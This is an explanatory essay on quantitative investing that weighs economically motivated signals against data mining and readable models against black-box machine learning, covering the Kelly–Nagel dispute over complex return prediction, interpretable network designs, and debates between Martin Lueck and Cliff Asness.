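Chen and Welch tested each signal alone, with monthly trading, and they note that machine-learned combinations and strategies that vary their exposure over time may do better. But they also cite the finding that combinations of many published signals, which earned 2.5% to 3.8% a month before costs through 2005, earned only 0% to 0.2% after costs in later years.

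Among the larger stocks, profitability signals were the strongest group, averaging about 0.25% a month before the adjustment for luck. Chen and Welch cite a survey in which academics had the most faith in profitability and momentum, and considered neither to be compensation for risk. The signals they trusted most are therefore not the kind that Cochrane's hope was about.

### Replies from defenders of theory

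On the investment site Alpha Architect, Larry Swedroe responded to an earlier version of the study by Chen and colleagues. He and Andrew Berkin invest in a factor only if it has earned a significant premium, persisted over time, worked in many markets, survived changes in its definition and remained profitable after costs, and if it has an explanation based on risk or behaviour. On this view, Chen and colleagues refuted only the idea that an explanation is enough, which Swedroe never held.

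This is a fair reply to anyone who buys a factor because an academic has explained it. But if an explanation is necessary, signals that pass only the other five tests should do worse than signals that pass all six. Nobody has run that comparison. In the nearest available evidence, published signals did no better than mined ones with the same backtested strength.

Swedroe also disputes how Chen and colleagues interpret the decay of risk-based signals. They argue that investors who learned about a new risk from a journal would sell the risky shares, which would raise the return for holding them. Swedroe replies that researchers usually discover risks that the market already prices. Publication may then attract investors who are happy to bear the risk, and their buying would lower the return. This could well explain why risk-based signals decayed, but it weakens his reason for preferring risk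 explanations, which is that other investors cannot trade the return away. If publication draws in enough money to shrink the return, an investor who relies on a risk-based signal faces the same threat as one who relies on other investors' mistakes.

Defenders of theory can also argue that these theories were bad and that better ones would do better. Chen and colleagues allow for this by limiting their conclusion to theory as practised in the papers they studied. An investor can use the argument only with a way to recognize better theories in advance, and neither publication in a good journal nor a rigorous model provided one.

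### What a rationale may still be good for

The ticker experiment supports using economic reasoning to limit the search to data plausibly related to companies' prospects. Mined accounting ratios kept about half of their return, while mined tickers kept none. That difference is much larger than any Chen and colleagues found between published theories and mining.

Asking for a rationale can also expose mistakes. The study did not test this, because Chen and colleagues lagged all their data and used formulas too simple to hide an error. Most signals in a fund's own search will be more likely to contain errors. If asking for a rationale exposes look-ahead bias or a wrong description, it would raise later returns by removing false signals, even if it does nothing for signals without errors.

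Knowing the source of a signal's return also helps an investor anticipate losses. Two signals with the same average return can lose money in very different circumstances. Chen and Welch point out that momentum is prone to crashes, which its average return does not reveal. A pension fund might reject a signal that pays well in most years but collapses in a crisis, when the fund's sponsor is least able to add money.

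A rationale that explains why other investors leave a pricing mistake uncorrected may be worth more than one that only identifies the mistake. McLean and Pontiff found higher returns where the portfolios concentrated on shares that are hard to trade or have large company-specific price swings. Traders find it costly or risky to correct prices in such shares. An investor trying to profit from the signal faces the same costs, so the remaining return may be too expensive to capture.

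A rationale may also show when a particular signal is about to fail, but averages over groups of signals cannot test this. Half of the return may have survived because some signals lasted and others failed, and an investor who could tell them apart early would do much better than the average. Researchers could test this directly with the 105 mispricing signals by checking whether the error described in each original paper, such as investors' slow reaction to share repurchases, continued after publication, and whether returns lasted longer where it did.

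## How much predictive power does a readable model give up?

A fund that combines many signals in one model can use a linear regression, which people can follow, or a more flexible model, such as a neural network. If the flexible model forecasts much better, insisting on a readable one costs the fund money.

Gu, Kelly and Xiu produced the best-known evidence for flexible models in 2020. They compared many types of model on US stocks and found that decision trees and neural networks clearly beat linear regression. Between 1987 and 2016, long-short portfolios built on their neural networks had a Sharpe ratio of 2.45 when stocks were weighted equally and 1.35 when they were weighted by market value.

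The models started from 94 company characteristics that earlier studies had linked to returns. An investor in 1987 could not have known which characteristics journals would later publish, so some of the models' performance may come from hindsight.

### Starting from 18,000 signals

Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*, tried to remove that hindsight. They applied 76 simple transformations, such as changes and ratios, to each of 240 items from company accounts, and had 18,113 signals left after dropping the meaningless and redundant ones. They trained boosted trees and neural networks on data from 1963 to 1986, forecast the next year's returns, and repeated this every year until 2019. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on two collections of published signals.

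| Inputs | Model | Sharpe ratio, equal weights | Sharpe ratio, larger companies weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 published signals | Boosted trees | 2.35 | 0.72 |
| 94 published signals | Neural networks | 2.21 to 2.81 | 0.88 to 1.25 |
| 207 published signals | Boosted trees | 3.64 | 1.25 |
| 207 published signals | Neural networks | 3.29 to 3.57 | 1.29 to 1.75 |
| 18,113 accounting signals | Boosted trees | 1.02 | 0.30 |
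| 18,113 accounting signals | Neural networks | 0.74 to 1.16 | 0.16 to 0.70 |
| 18,113 accounting signals | Simple ranking rule | 1.60 | 1.17 |

The models did far better with published signals than with the 18,113 signals drawn only from annual accounts, and Li, Rossi and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of inputs. But some of the gap is probably due to fresher data. The models with published signals forecast one month ahead and used fast-moving inputs such as momentum, while the models with the 18,113 signals forecast a year ahead.

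Careful selection of inputs can help even without hindsight. Li, Rossi and colleagues gave boosted trees every monthly return from the previous ten years and got a Sharpe ratio of 1.77 with equal weights. Other researchers had used only the previous 24 months, which an investor could plausibly have chosen at the time, and reported a ratio of 2.96, although they tested an earlier period.

The most surprising result in the table is that the ranking rule beat both the trees and the networks using the same 18,113 signals. Each year, the rule forms a long-short portfolio from every signal and ranks the signals by the t-statistic of their past alpha. It then buys the portfolios of the top tenth and shorts those of the bottom tenth.

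The rule is easy to understand, even though it uses about 3,600 signals at a time, too many to read. Its weights are fixed for the year, so a validator can pick any signal and check its sign. The trees can't be checked this way, and their most important signals included some based on excise taxes and on minority interests (outside shareholders' stakes in a company's subsidiaries). It is hard to see why either should predict returns.

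The ranking rule overlapped more with known factors than the trees did. After Li, Rossi and colleagues controlled for Fama and French's five factors and momentum, the rule's equal-weighted return fell from 0.87% to 0.63% a month, while the trees' return rose from 0.95% to 1.08%. But the trees' alpha was less steady, with a t-statistic of 5.6 against 7.2 for the rule.

A crude rule can outperform the trees here because it has little to estimate. It needs one number per signal and averages thousands of signals, so the errors largely cancel. Fitting the trees also requires estimating which of the 18,113 signals matter in combination, and this is easy to get wrong with a few decades of noisy returns.

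### Twelve thousand weights and twelve months of data

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, prove under certain assumptions that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. In a set of slides, *The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Kelly advises using as many parameters as a computer can handle. Kelly, who works at Yale and at the fund manager AQR, argues that a small model is preferable only if it is correctly specified, and that no model ever is.

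Their main test forecasts the US stock market's monthly return above cash from 15 variables. Fourteen are standard in this field, such as the dividend yield, inflation and the Treasury bill rate, and the other is the market's return in the previous month. A linear regression on these would have 15 slopes. To get a much larger model from the same data, they used random Fourier features. For each feature pair $i$, the computer draws 15 random numbers $\omega_i$ from a bell curve, multiplies them by the 15 variables $x$, adds up the results and passes the total through two waves:

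$$\sin(2\,\omega_i'x),\qquad \cos(2\,\omega_i'x)$$

With two variables, for example $x=(0.5,-0.2)$ and $\omega=(1.1,-0.7)$, the weighted sum is 0.55 + 0.14 = 0.69. Doubling it gives 1.38, and the two features are the sine and cosine of that number, 0.98 and 0.19. Each random draw of $\omega$ produces two features, so 6,000 draws produce 12,000. Kelly points out that this is a two-layer neural network in which the first layer's weights are random and only the second layer's are estimated.

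The researchers estimated those weights from only the latest 12 months of returns. With 12 returns and 12,000 weights, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and ridgeless regression picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. For example, suppose there is one month to fit, with a return of 2%, and two features with values of 1 and 2. Any weights with $\beta_1+2\beta_2=2$ fit exactly, including (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−10, 6), but the last pair would give wild forecasts as soon as the features changed. Ridgeless regression picks (0.4, 0.8).

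Extra features can make the forecasts steadier. If a third feature also had a value of 2, the chosen weights would be about (0.22, 0.44, 0.44), and the sum of squares would fall from 0.80 to 0.44. But when the number of features is about equal to the number of months, only one set of weights fits exactly, and it may be extreme. Forecast errors therefore rise sharply at around 12 features and fall again as more are added, a pattern statisticians call double descent.

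Ridge regression goes further by adding a penalty on large weights. It chooses $\beta$ to minimise

$$\frac1T\sum_t\left(R_{t+1}-S_t'\beta\right)^2+z\sum_j\beta_j^2$$

where $S_t$ holds the features, $T$ is the number of months and $z$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ridgeless regression is the limit as $z$ approaches zero.

Each month the strategy bought the market in proportion to the forecast, or shorted it when the forecast was negative. On data from 1926 to 2020, its out-of-sample annual Sharpe ratio rose with the number of features to about 0.4, compared with about 0.5 for holding the market. But its alpha against the market had a t-statistic of 2.9, so combining the two would have given a higher Sharpe ratio than holding the market alone.

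Kelly reports the same pattern in international shares, bonds, commodities and currencies. He adds that the pattern does not justify including arbitrary predictors, and recommends starting with all the plausibly relevant ones. Even this approach relies on economic judgement to choose the inputs.

### Nagel's diagnosis

A year is very little data for forecasting returns. The dividend yield and most of the other variables barely move in 12 months, and economists usually want decades of returns before they trust such a forecast. In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Nagel (2025) worked out what the model does with its 12 observations.

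He started from a piece of algebra that applies to ridgeless regression whenever there are more features than observations. The forecast can be rewritten as

$$\hat r_{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{12}w_{t,k}\,r_{t-k+1},\qquad w_t'=z_t'Z'(ZZ')^{-1}$$

Here $z_t$ holds today's features and $Z$ holds the features for the 12 training months, one row per month. The 12,000 weights reduce to 12, one for each past return, and each depends on how closely today's features resemble those of the month before that return.

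With thousands of random Fourier features, this resemblance is approximately a simple function of the 15 original variables:

$$k(x_t,x_{t-k})=e^{-2\lVert x_t-x_{t-k}\rVert^2}$$

If the variables have moved a distance of 0.3 since a given month, that month's resemblance to today is 0.84. At a distance of 0.6 it is 0.49, and at 1.0 it is 0.14. Because the variables move slowly, the most recent months nearly always resemble today most, so their returns get the most weight. The forecast therefore rises after recent gains, which makes this a momentum strategy. When the variables are volatile, every past month resembles today less, so all the weights shrink and the strategy takes a smaller position.

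Nagel concluded that the model was roughly equivalent to a formula that fits on one line:

$$\hat r_{t+1}=0.05\times\frac{1}{\hat\sigma_x^2}\sum_{k=0}^{11}\frac{12-k}{78}\,r_{t-k}$$

The latest return has a weight of 12/78, or 15%, and the oldest has 1/78, or about 1%. $\hat\sigma_x^2$ is the average variance of the 15 variables over the past year, and if it doubles, the position halves.

He then ran two experiments. In the first, he altered the market's returns so that good months tended to be followed by bad ones. A model that had learned momentum from the data should have stopped using it. In the second, he kept the real returns but rebuilt the 15 variables, randomly flipping the sign of each monthly shock. This destroyed most of their information about future returns but preserved how slowly they moved and when they were volatile. The table gives the appraisal ratio relative to the market,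 with t-statistics in brackets.

| Strategy | Real data | Returns that reverse | Scrambled variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 features | 0.26 (2.4) | −0.19 (−1.8) | 0.23 (2.2) |
| One-line momentum formula | 0.39 (3.7) | −0.43 (−4.1) | 0.39 (3.7) |

The big model kept buying after good months when returns reversed, and it lost money. It did almost as well as before when the variables had lost most of their information. Nagel also tested the big model's actual returns against both the market and the one-line formula. Its alpha fell by about two-thirds, with a t-statistic of 0.9.

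Nagel validated a black box economically without interpreting any of its 12,000 weights. He derived a rationale from how the model works, then tested the rationale's other implications. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou had noticed that the strategy cut its holdings before recessions, and took this as something the model had learned. Nagel's explanation is that the strategy holds less whenever the variables are volatile. Both explanations fit the real trades, so only the experiments could distinguish them.

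A post-hoc explanation would probably have missed this. SHAP attributes a forecast to the model's inputs, which here are variables such as the dividend yield. Eleven of the 12 past returns are not inputs and affect the forecast only through the fitted weights. SHAP might therefore have ranked the economic variables in a sensible-looking order, even though the model mostly averages recent returns.

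Nagel found that nearly all the gains came before the end of the 1970s, so a validator who knows that the strategy is momentum can also ask whether the index still has momentum and why it should. The technique depends on estimating only the last layer of the model, however, and a network that also trains its first layer has no such simple formula.

### How much could twelve months teach?

Nagel also asked how well any such model could do if complexity were the source of the returns. He assumed that the true forecast depends on $P$ unrelated, similarly important predictors and that the investor knows which ones to use. Twelve observations ($T = 12$) can reveal only 12 directions in a space of $P$ dimensions, so even if returns contained no noise, the monthly Sharpe ratio would be roughly $\sqrt{T/P}$.

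For 12 months and 12,000 predictors, that is 0.03 a month, or about 0.1 a year, well below the strategy's appraisal ratio of about 0.3. With realistic noise, it drops to about 0.02 a year. Measuring returns daily wouldn't help much, because slow-moving predictors barely change from one day to the next.

The assumption that predictors are unrelated is strict, because random Fourier features are all built from the same 15 variables and may be easier to learn from. But even without it, Nagel is right that one year of data cannot reveal much of the true relationship if that relationship is as complicated as the model.

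He agrees that a large model with suitable shrinkage will often beat a small one that leaves out relevant predictors, but he disputes the claim that it can do so with so little data.

### Averages, intercepts and the reply

Other critics questioned how Kelly, Malamud and Zhou measured performance. Because the features are random, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou repeated the exercise 1,000 times and averaged the Sharpe ratios. According to Nagel, Jonathan Berk objected that no investor could have earned the average of 1,000 ratios. When Daniel Buncic instead averaged the 1,000 forecasts and measured the single strategy based on them, the advantage of larger models disappeared.

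The order of averaging matters most for small models. When a model has only a handful of random features, its performance can depend on which features are drawn, and averaging the forecasts cancels much of that variation. At 12,000 features the draws hardly differ, so Nagel's own results do not depend on the order of averaging.

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, replied that the challenges have little bearing on either the theory or the findings. They argue that averaging many small models, as Buncic does, effectively builds one large model. This is a fair point, since a thousand models with 12 features each use 12,000 features in total. It also means that Buncic's averaged small models are no easier to read than the large one.

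Slides from a Korean seminar, *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), summarise other parts of the exchange. Cartea, Jin and Shi showed that the benefit of complexity shrinks when the predictors contain measurement errors, and the reply was that enough added noise will break any model. Kelly and Malamud answered Nagel by replacing the 15 variables with artificial ones that moved just as slowly but were unrelated to returns, and the forecasting power vanished. They also said that Nagel's formula is an after-the-fact distillation of their model.

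Nagel answers that their artificial variables had constant volatility, so the strategy lost its signal for when to hold less. When he scrambled the variables but preserved their changes in volatility, the strategy kept its returns. He concedes that volatile predictors may contain genuine information about future returns. Both sides accept that the strategy uses the predictors' volatility, but Nagel says the method makes it do so whatever the data contain.

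The point about distillation is harder to dismiss, because Nagel chose his formula after studying the big model and its results. A black box that leads a researcher to a formula is useful, because the fund can then trade the formula. But the formula's higher ratio is not a fair forecast of its future performance.

*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a benchmark that long predates the dispute, the average of the last 12 months' returns. It concentrates on another of Berk's objections, that Kelly, Malamud and Zhou left out the intercept, the constant that a regression forecasts when its features contribute nothing. The defence in the seminar slides is that an intercept would let the model pick up well-known momentum. Guo and colleagues reply that the average market return, scaled by its volatility,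 is far from zero (its t-statistic is 5), so the features have to stand in for the missing intercept.

They ran the 12,000-feature model both ways with a moderate penalty and compared the Sharpe ratios. The last column reports a test of whether the strategy earned anything beyond the market and the 12-month average.

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 | t-statistic of extra return, 1931–2020 |
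|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 | |
| 12-month average | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 | |
| 12,000 features, with intercept | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 12,000 features, no intercept | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 1.8 |

With an intercept, the model's returns had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the 12-month average. Without one, the t-statistic of the extra return came close to the usual threshold of 1.96, so the original design may contain a little more information than the average does. Neither version beat the market or had a significant alpha after 1975.

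Guo and colleagues also chose the penalty each month by testing the options on recent data. In 48% of months they selected the largest penalty available, which shrinks every weight almost to zero and leaves only the intercept. They prove that this is the right choice when the features have no predictive power. The median effective degrees of freedom, which measures how many parameters a model uses after shrinkage, was about 2.5. A model with 12,000 weights can therefore behave like one with two or three, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how complicated a model's behaviour is. Kelly and Malamud also distinguish between nominal and effective complexity.

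As a last check, Guo and colleagues ran 100 trials that paired each month's returns with predictors from another, randomly chosen period. About two-thirds of these meaningless pairings had a higher Sharpe ratio than the real one, although the differences were tiny. On the US market index, 12,000 features added little or nothing to an average simple enough to calculate by hand.

### Where complexity has more to work with

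The argument about tiny samples is weaker for models that rank individual stocks, because they can use thousands of returns a month, while the market index provides only one. Didisheim, Ke, Kelly and Malamud applied similar methods to US stocks. They turned 130 company characteristics into thousands of random features, built a portfolio from each feature, and combined the portfolios to maximize the Sharpe ratio. Kelly reports that the result outperformed the usual models with about five factors.

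Nagel finds this evidence more convincing. Didisheim and colleagues got substantially higher Sharpe ratios when they trained on 360 months than on 12, as a model that learns from data should. For the market index, the shortest window did best. Nagel still warns that with a short window, a stock's own recent history will usually be the closest match to its present, so the model will again tend towards momentum.

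Kelly also checks whether the stock model's returns are related to the future of the economy, as they should be if they are compensation for risk. He found that a year in which the model's portfolio returned one standard deviation more than average preceded a 3% rise in industrial production over three years and a 7.5% fall in a measure of economic uncertainty over two. Like Nagel's experiments, this tests a rationale without reading the model's weights. It is weaker evidence, though, because the ordinary stock market also rises before the economy improves. Kelly would need to show that the complex portfolio predicts the economy better than the market does.

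### A network that must pass through analysts' forecasts

Some researchers try to keep a flexible model's accuracy while making part of it readable. In *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns*, Kim, Jeong and Jang (2025) force all of a neural network's information about a company through nine measures of analysts' consensus that investors already understand, such as how far analysts have revised their earnings forecasts and how much they disagree. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck.

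The model has two stages:

$$\hat C_{i,t}=f(\text{company data},\ \text{economic data}),\qquad \hat R_{i,t+h}=g(\hat C_{i,t})$$

The first stage, $f$, is a neural network that estimates the nine consensus measures $\hat C_{i,t}$ from 114 characteristics of company $i$ and a summary of 123 economic indicators. It never receives the analysts' actual figures as inputs. The second stage, $g$, is a linear model that uses the nine estimates to forecast the return over the next $h$ months. A setting called $\lambda$ controls how strongly training pushes the estimates to match the analysts' figures. When $\lambda$ is zero, the estimates can take any values that help to forecast returns.

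A validator can read the second stage like a linear regression. A positive weight on upward revisions, for example, fits the idea that prices adjust slowly to good news. The constraint may also improve accuracy, because the network cannot use patterns unrelated to what analysts respond to.

On US data from 1994 to 2023, covering 4,683 companies, the constrained model explained 10.46% of the out-of-sample variation in annual returns, compared with 7.63% for a standard deep network. The long-short portfolio also improved as $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 0.3. Its average return increased from 1.53% to 2.20% a month, and its Sharpe ratio from 1.10 to 1.44. Kim, Jeong and Jang claim the improvement particularly for long horizons, so it may not carry over to a fund that trades on one-month forecasts.

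The gain is also uncertain. Thirty years of data contain at most 30 separate annual periods, and training used some of them. Even over the full 30 years, each Sharpe ratio would have a standard error of nearly 0.2, so a gap of 0.34 would be weak evidence of a real difference unless the two portfolios' returns were highly correlated.

It is also unclear how readable the model is. On average, the estimates explained 24% of the variation in the real consensus measures. A number labelled "earnings revisions" may therefore contain a lot that has nothing to do with revisions, especially since training also rewards the network for predicting returns. The linear stage shows how the labelled numbers affect the forecast, but the neural network that produces them is as opaque as any other. A validator could partly test the labels by replacing the estimates with analysts' actual figures and checking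 how much the forecasts change.

### Many candidates, few factors

Another approach searches a huge set of features but keeps only a few. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (Afsharhajari and Li, 2026) uses the stock data and 130 characteristics of Didisheim and colleagues, with a training window of 60 months. It compares two ways of choosing among the many feature combinations that fit the training data perfectly. Ridgeless regression, the dense method, minimizes the sum of the squared weights, while basis pursuit, the sparse method, minimizes the sum of their absolute values.

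In the earlier small example, where $\beta_1+2\beta_2=2$, ridgeless regression chose (0.4, 0.8), whose absolute weights add up to 1.2. Basis pursuit chooses (0, 1), whose absolute weights add up to 1, and drops the first feature completely. In general, it never needs more features than there are months, so with 60 months it needs at most 60.

Basis pursuit kept only about 31 to 33 features, however many it could choose from. In the test period from 1993 to 2023, the sparse portfolio had higher average returns and the dense one had lower volatility. The sparse portfolio had the better Sharpe ratio only when there were more than about 2,000 candidate features for each month of data. That threshold is hard to interpret because the paper gives inconsistent figures for the largest number of candidates. It states a maximum of 30,000, or 500 per month, but its charts run to 5,000 per month.

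Afsharhajari and Li see this as reconciling complexity with economists' preference for a few factors. There are only 32 factors, but they are not readable. Each is the cosine of a random mixture of 130 characteristics. Writing one down takes 132 numbers, including its shift and its portfolio weight, so all 32 take 4,224, more than the 3,713 parameters of the small neural network discussed earlier. None of the 32 corresponds to a concept such as value or profitability that a validator could compare with a rationale.

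The method would help a validator more if the candidates were short formulas. If a search over thousands of readable ratios kept 32, a committee could check them in a day. Afsharhajari and Li did not test such a search, and the performance of random mixtures is little evidence of how well it would do.

### What the cost depends on

The return a readable model gives up varies, and in several of these comparisons the simpler model did better. The amount of data matters most. A flexible model has to estimate its interactions from past returns, so it is weakest on a single index with a short history and has the best chance of beating a simpler one with thousands of companies and decades of training data. State Street's currency test was closer to the first case, and a linear regression did about as well as the flexible models.

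The boosted trees of Li, Rossi and colleagues had a Sharpe ratio of 1.02 with one set of inputs and 3.64 with another. That gap is far larger than the one between trees and neural networks given the same inputs. A fair comparison trains both models on the same inputs, because a fund that compares a readable model on its old data with a neural network on new data will credit the network with an improvement that came mostly from the data.

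The effect of trading costs depends on the forecast horizon. Recent returns help a flexible model forecast the next month, but they change quickly, so the model trades a lot. Li, Rossi and colleagues found that all their strategies based on past returns lost money after trading costs, including the one with a Sharpe ratio of 1.77 before costs. Their strategies based on annual accounts, updated once a year, remained profitable. Most Sharpe ratios in this debate are calculated before costs, so they make flexible models that trade often look better than they would be for an investor.

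When Li, Rossi and colleagues gave more weight to larger companies, the ratio for the trees trained on 18,113 signals fell by about 70%, while the ratio for the ranking rule fell by about a quarter. Much of the flexible models' advantage again seems to come from small companies.

Even a real difference may be too small for an investor to detect. Over the 33 years of that study, each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.18. If the two strategies are independent, the ranking rule's lead of 0.58 over the trees with equal weights has a t-statistic of about 2.3. Most gaps between competing models are smaller than that, and most funds have far less than 33 years of data to compare them with. With ten years of data, a black box would need a Sharpe ratio about 0.9 higher than an independent readable model's for the difference to reach a t-statistic of 2.

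## Should investors refuse models they cannot interpret?

A fund with ten years of data can seldom tell whether a black box beats a readable model, so its managers need other grounds for deciding whether to use the black box. Two of the best-known quantitative investors disagree about this. Martin Lueck co-founded AHL, one of the first firms to trade by computer model, and is now president of Aspect Capital, which manages $9 billion. In the Financial Times' *Quant pioneer Martin Lueck warns against handing over trading to AI*, he says he won't stake his company's reputation on positions if he has no idea why the model took them. Cliff Asness, who founded the much larger AQR Capital Management, told the newspaper in 2025 that his fund used patterns its researchers sometimes could not explain, and that he thought this was clearly worth it.

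Lueck asks for "some kind of hypothesis", which is different from asking for a model that a person can read. The formula built from preferred stock and minimum rent is easy to read, but nobody has a hypothesis for it. Nagel found a hypothesis for a model with 12,000 weights without reading any of them. The debate should therefore be about whether investors should refuse a model unless they can state what it bets on and why the bet should make money, precisely enough that evidence could prove them wrong. Readable models make this condition easier to meet.

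### Errors caught before trading

A backtest can't reveal errors that it also contains. In the experiment with 280 formulas, UltimateAlphaComposite passed the main statistical tests although its formula contradicted its rationale for some companies. Anyone who compares the two can find this fault in minutes. Under the condition, somebody must make that comparison before the fund invests.

Neural networks can also go wrong in ways that are hard to anticipate. Jonathan Hall, in *Monsters in the deep?*, a 2024 speech for the Bank of England, separates two dangers in trading algorithms. In model failure, the network doesn't do what its builders asked. His example is an image network that mistook a panda for a gibbon after researchers changed the pixels by amounts too small to see. In misspecification, the network does what its builders asked, but they asked for the wrong thing. A committee that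 is told what a model bets on may notice this mistake. A written hypothesis helps less with model failure, because a validator has to try unusual inputs to find the failure.

Ordinary testing catches many errors without a hypothesis about why a signal works. For instance, a program can add later data, recompute a network's past predictions, and flag any that change. Other errors arise after approval, and a good rationale does not prevent them.

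In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced a settlement with the hedge fund manager Two Sigma over poorly protected models. Employees had recognised by March 2019 that too many people could change the parameters the models used in live trading, but the firm did not fix this until August 2023. In the meantime one employee altered more than a dozen models without permission, which led Two Sigma to make trades for clients that it would not otherwise have made. The firm repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

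Each of those models could have had an excellent rationale when the firm approved it. The fund needed to restrict who could change the parameters, log every change, and compare the live parameters with the approved ones each morning. That comparison is as easy for a network as for a formula, because a computer can reduce thousands of weights to a short code that changes whenever any weight does. Interpretability helps find mistakes in a model's design, but a fund that relies on it to catch operational mistakes will miss most of them.

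### A broken strategy or an unlucky one

Suppose an investor expects a strategy to earn 5% a year above cash with a volatility of 10%, but allows a 20% chance that it is broken and no longer earns anything above cash on average. Over the next three years it loses 6% relative to cash. This loss is about twice as likely if the strategy is broken as if it still works, so the chance that it is broken rises to 33%. Most investors would find that too high to ignore but too low to justify selling.

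If the strategy uses the inventory signal, the investor can also check whether companies with rising inventories still report weaker profits. Suppose this pattern disappears in 80% of cases where the strategy has stopped working and in 10% of cases where it still works.

| What the investor knows | Chance that the strategy is broken |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| It lost 6% in three years | 33% |
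| It lost 6%, and profits no longer weaken | 80% |
| It lost 6%, but profits still weaken | 10% |

The check on profits is far more informative than three years of returns. With a black box, the investor doesn't know what to check. The investor can test whether the network still reacts to its inputs as it did at launch, but that test detects changes in the model, not the changes in the market that the investor is worried about.

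The 80% and 10% are illustrations, and the argument depends on the gap between them. A vague story that fits any outcome would make the two numbers equal, and the investor would learn nothing from the check. Published evidence is also discouraging, since signals with an academic rationale lasted no longer than data-mined ones.

Opponents of the condition would instead use a loss limit, which works on any model and requires no theory of why the model makes money. A loss limit caps the damage from a strategy that has stopped working, but the three-year limit described earlier would miss most such strategies.

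### Whether clients stay through the losses

Even a good strategy fails its clients if they leave before it recovers. In *Cliff Asness*, a June 2025 episode of Morningstar's podcast The Long View, Asness said that unconventional losses are harder to sit through than conventional ones, which other investors suffer too, as when the whole stock market falls. In an interview with the investment news site ISN, also titled *Cliff Asness*, he recalls bad periods of up to two and a half years. He thinks the length of a bad period matters at least as much as its depth, because the manager has to keep giving the same investors the same explanation.

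A simple model shows how much patience could be worth. If a strategy's returns above cash follow a steady random walk with Sharpe ratio $S$ and volatility $\sigma$, the chance that it ever stands a fraction $L$ below its starting value is

$$P=e^{-2SL/\sigma}$$

Suppose clients leave a strategy they understand after a loss of 25%, and one they don't understand after a loss of 10%. If both strategies have a volatility of 10%, an interpretable strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has an 8% chance of ever losing its clients. A black box with a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 has a 30% chance, and would need a ratio of 1.25 to reduce that to 8%. On these assumptions, a modest advantage in forecasting does not make up for much less patient clients.

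Nobody seems to have measured whether explanations make clients much more patient, but AQR's history suggests that they don't guarantee patience. The firm built its reputation on well-known signals such as value and momentum, which it explained in many papers. Bloomberg's *The Human Factor* (2018) put its assets at $226 billion in the autumn of 2018. By April 2025 they were $128 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025). The fall combines investment losses with withdrawals, so it doesn't show how many clients left.

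Readable signals can also produce losses that are hard to explain. Financial Advisor's *AQR's Asness* reports that Asness told a conference "in a tough year, you need intuition", but he had no single intuitive explanation for the poor results of quantitative strategies in 2018. He said it was easier to explain why one component, such as value, had lagged than to explain a whole portfolio of factors, especially over a short period.

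Lueck's experience is a better argument for openness. One of his key reasons for leaving Man Group, which had bought AHL, was that he wanted to tell investors more about what drove the models. AHL's staff could follow its models, but clients could not because the firm did not describe them at the time. A client who knows only the returns can't tell whether the manager understands the model. A manager who agrees to use only interpretable models therefore has to explain them to clients if interpretability is to make those clients more patient.

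### How AQR changed its mind

AQR once had something close to Lueck's condition. Asness says on The Long View that the firm tried to base half of each decision on the data, including results since it began trading the signal, and half on whether the signal made sense, to prevent data mining. For example, he wouldn't buy or sell shares according to which American football conference wins the Super Bowl, no matter how well that rule had worked.

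In 2016, AQR's Asness doubted that machine learning would replace people in fundamental investment decisions. He expected it to dominate high-frequency trading, where firms have a great deal of data and can repeat the same experiment many times (Bloomberg, *AQR’s Asness Says Machine Learning Won’t Replace Stock-Pickers*, 2016).

*Can Machines “Learn” Finance?* (Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz, 2020), by three AQR researchers, stresses economic theory and human expertise. Institutional Investor's *AQR’s Problem With Machine Learning* summarises an earlier version of their argument. Returns are hard to predict because competing traders act on any information until prices reflect it, whereas photographs of cats don't change once a program learns to recognise them. The researchers expected machine learning to help first with problems such as forecasting risk and trading costs. The magazine adds that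 managers have to explain their models to investors, which is not always easy with machine learning.

According to Hopkins's *Cliff Asness on Quant Investing and AI’s Role in Finance*, a colleague helped change Asness's mind by asking what AI would add if its results always had a simple intuition behind them. Asness says his discomfort had probably slowed the firm's work on AI by a year or two.

An investor who accepts only patterns with a familiar explanation will never profit from patterns that lack one. But unexplained patterns may not be real, because noise produces them too, and returns data contain far more noise than signal.

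By April 2025, machine learning powered about a fifth of the trading signals in AQR's flagship fund, and the firm was raising outside money for two machine-learning strategies. Climateer Investing's *AQR's Hard to Believe Study Spurs Clash* (2025), a repost of a Bloomberg story from that August, reports that AQR had also said not every trading signal needs to be backed by economic theory.

People at AQR still choose the factors. On The Long View, Asness explains that the firm starts from factors it already believes in and lets machines set their weights. He says a machine that could invent any factor would overfit enormously. The first version of this approach used Bayesian updating, which adjusts a belief as new results arrive. Suppose the firm believes that a factor has a Sharpe ratio of 0.40, give or take 0.20, and the factor then earns nothing for five years. An estimate from five years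 of returns has a standard error of 0.45, so the firm's estimate falls only to 0.33. A person who lived through those years might well have lowered the estimate much further. Asness expects the mechanical methods to make AQR's results less streaky, because people can't help imposing a philosophy on the weights.

Researchers sometimes can't explain the patterns they find. Asness told ISN that AQR still gives the economic story the most credence, but less than it used to. Part of its evidence for the change is its own research, in which AQR reports that complex models improved its stock-selection strategies by 50% to 100% compared with a simple linear approach. But AQR sells strategies of this kind, and in other comparisons the advantage depended heavily on the inputs, company size and trading costs. Asness also told ISN that machine learning would not triple risk-adjusted returns.

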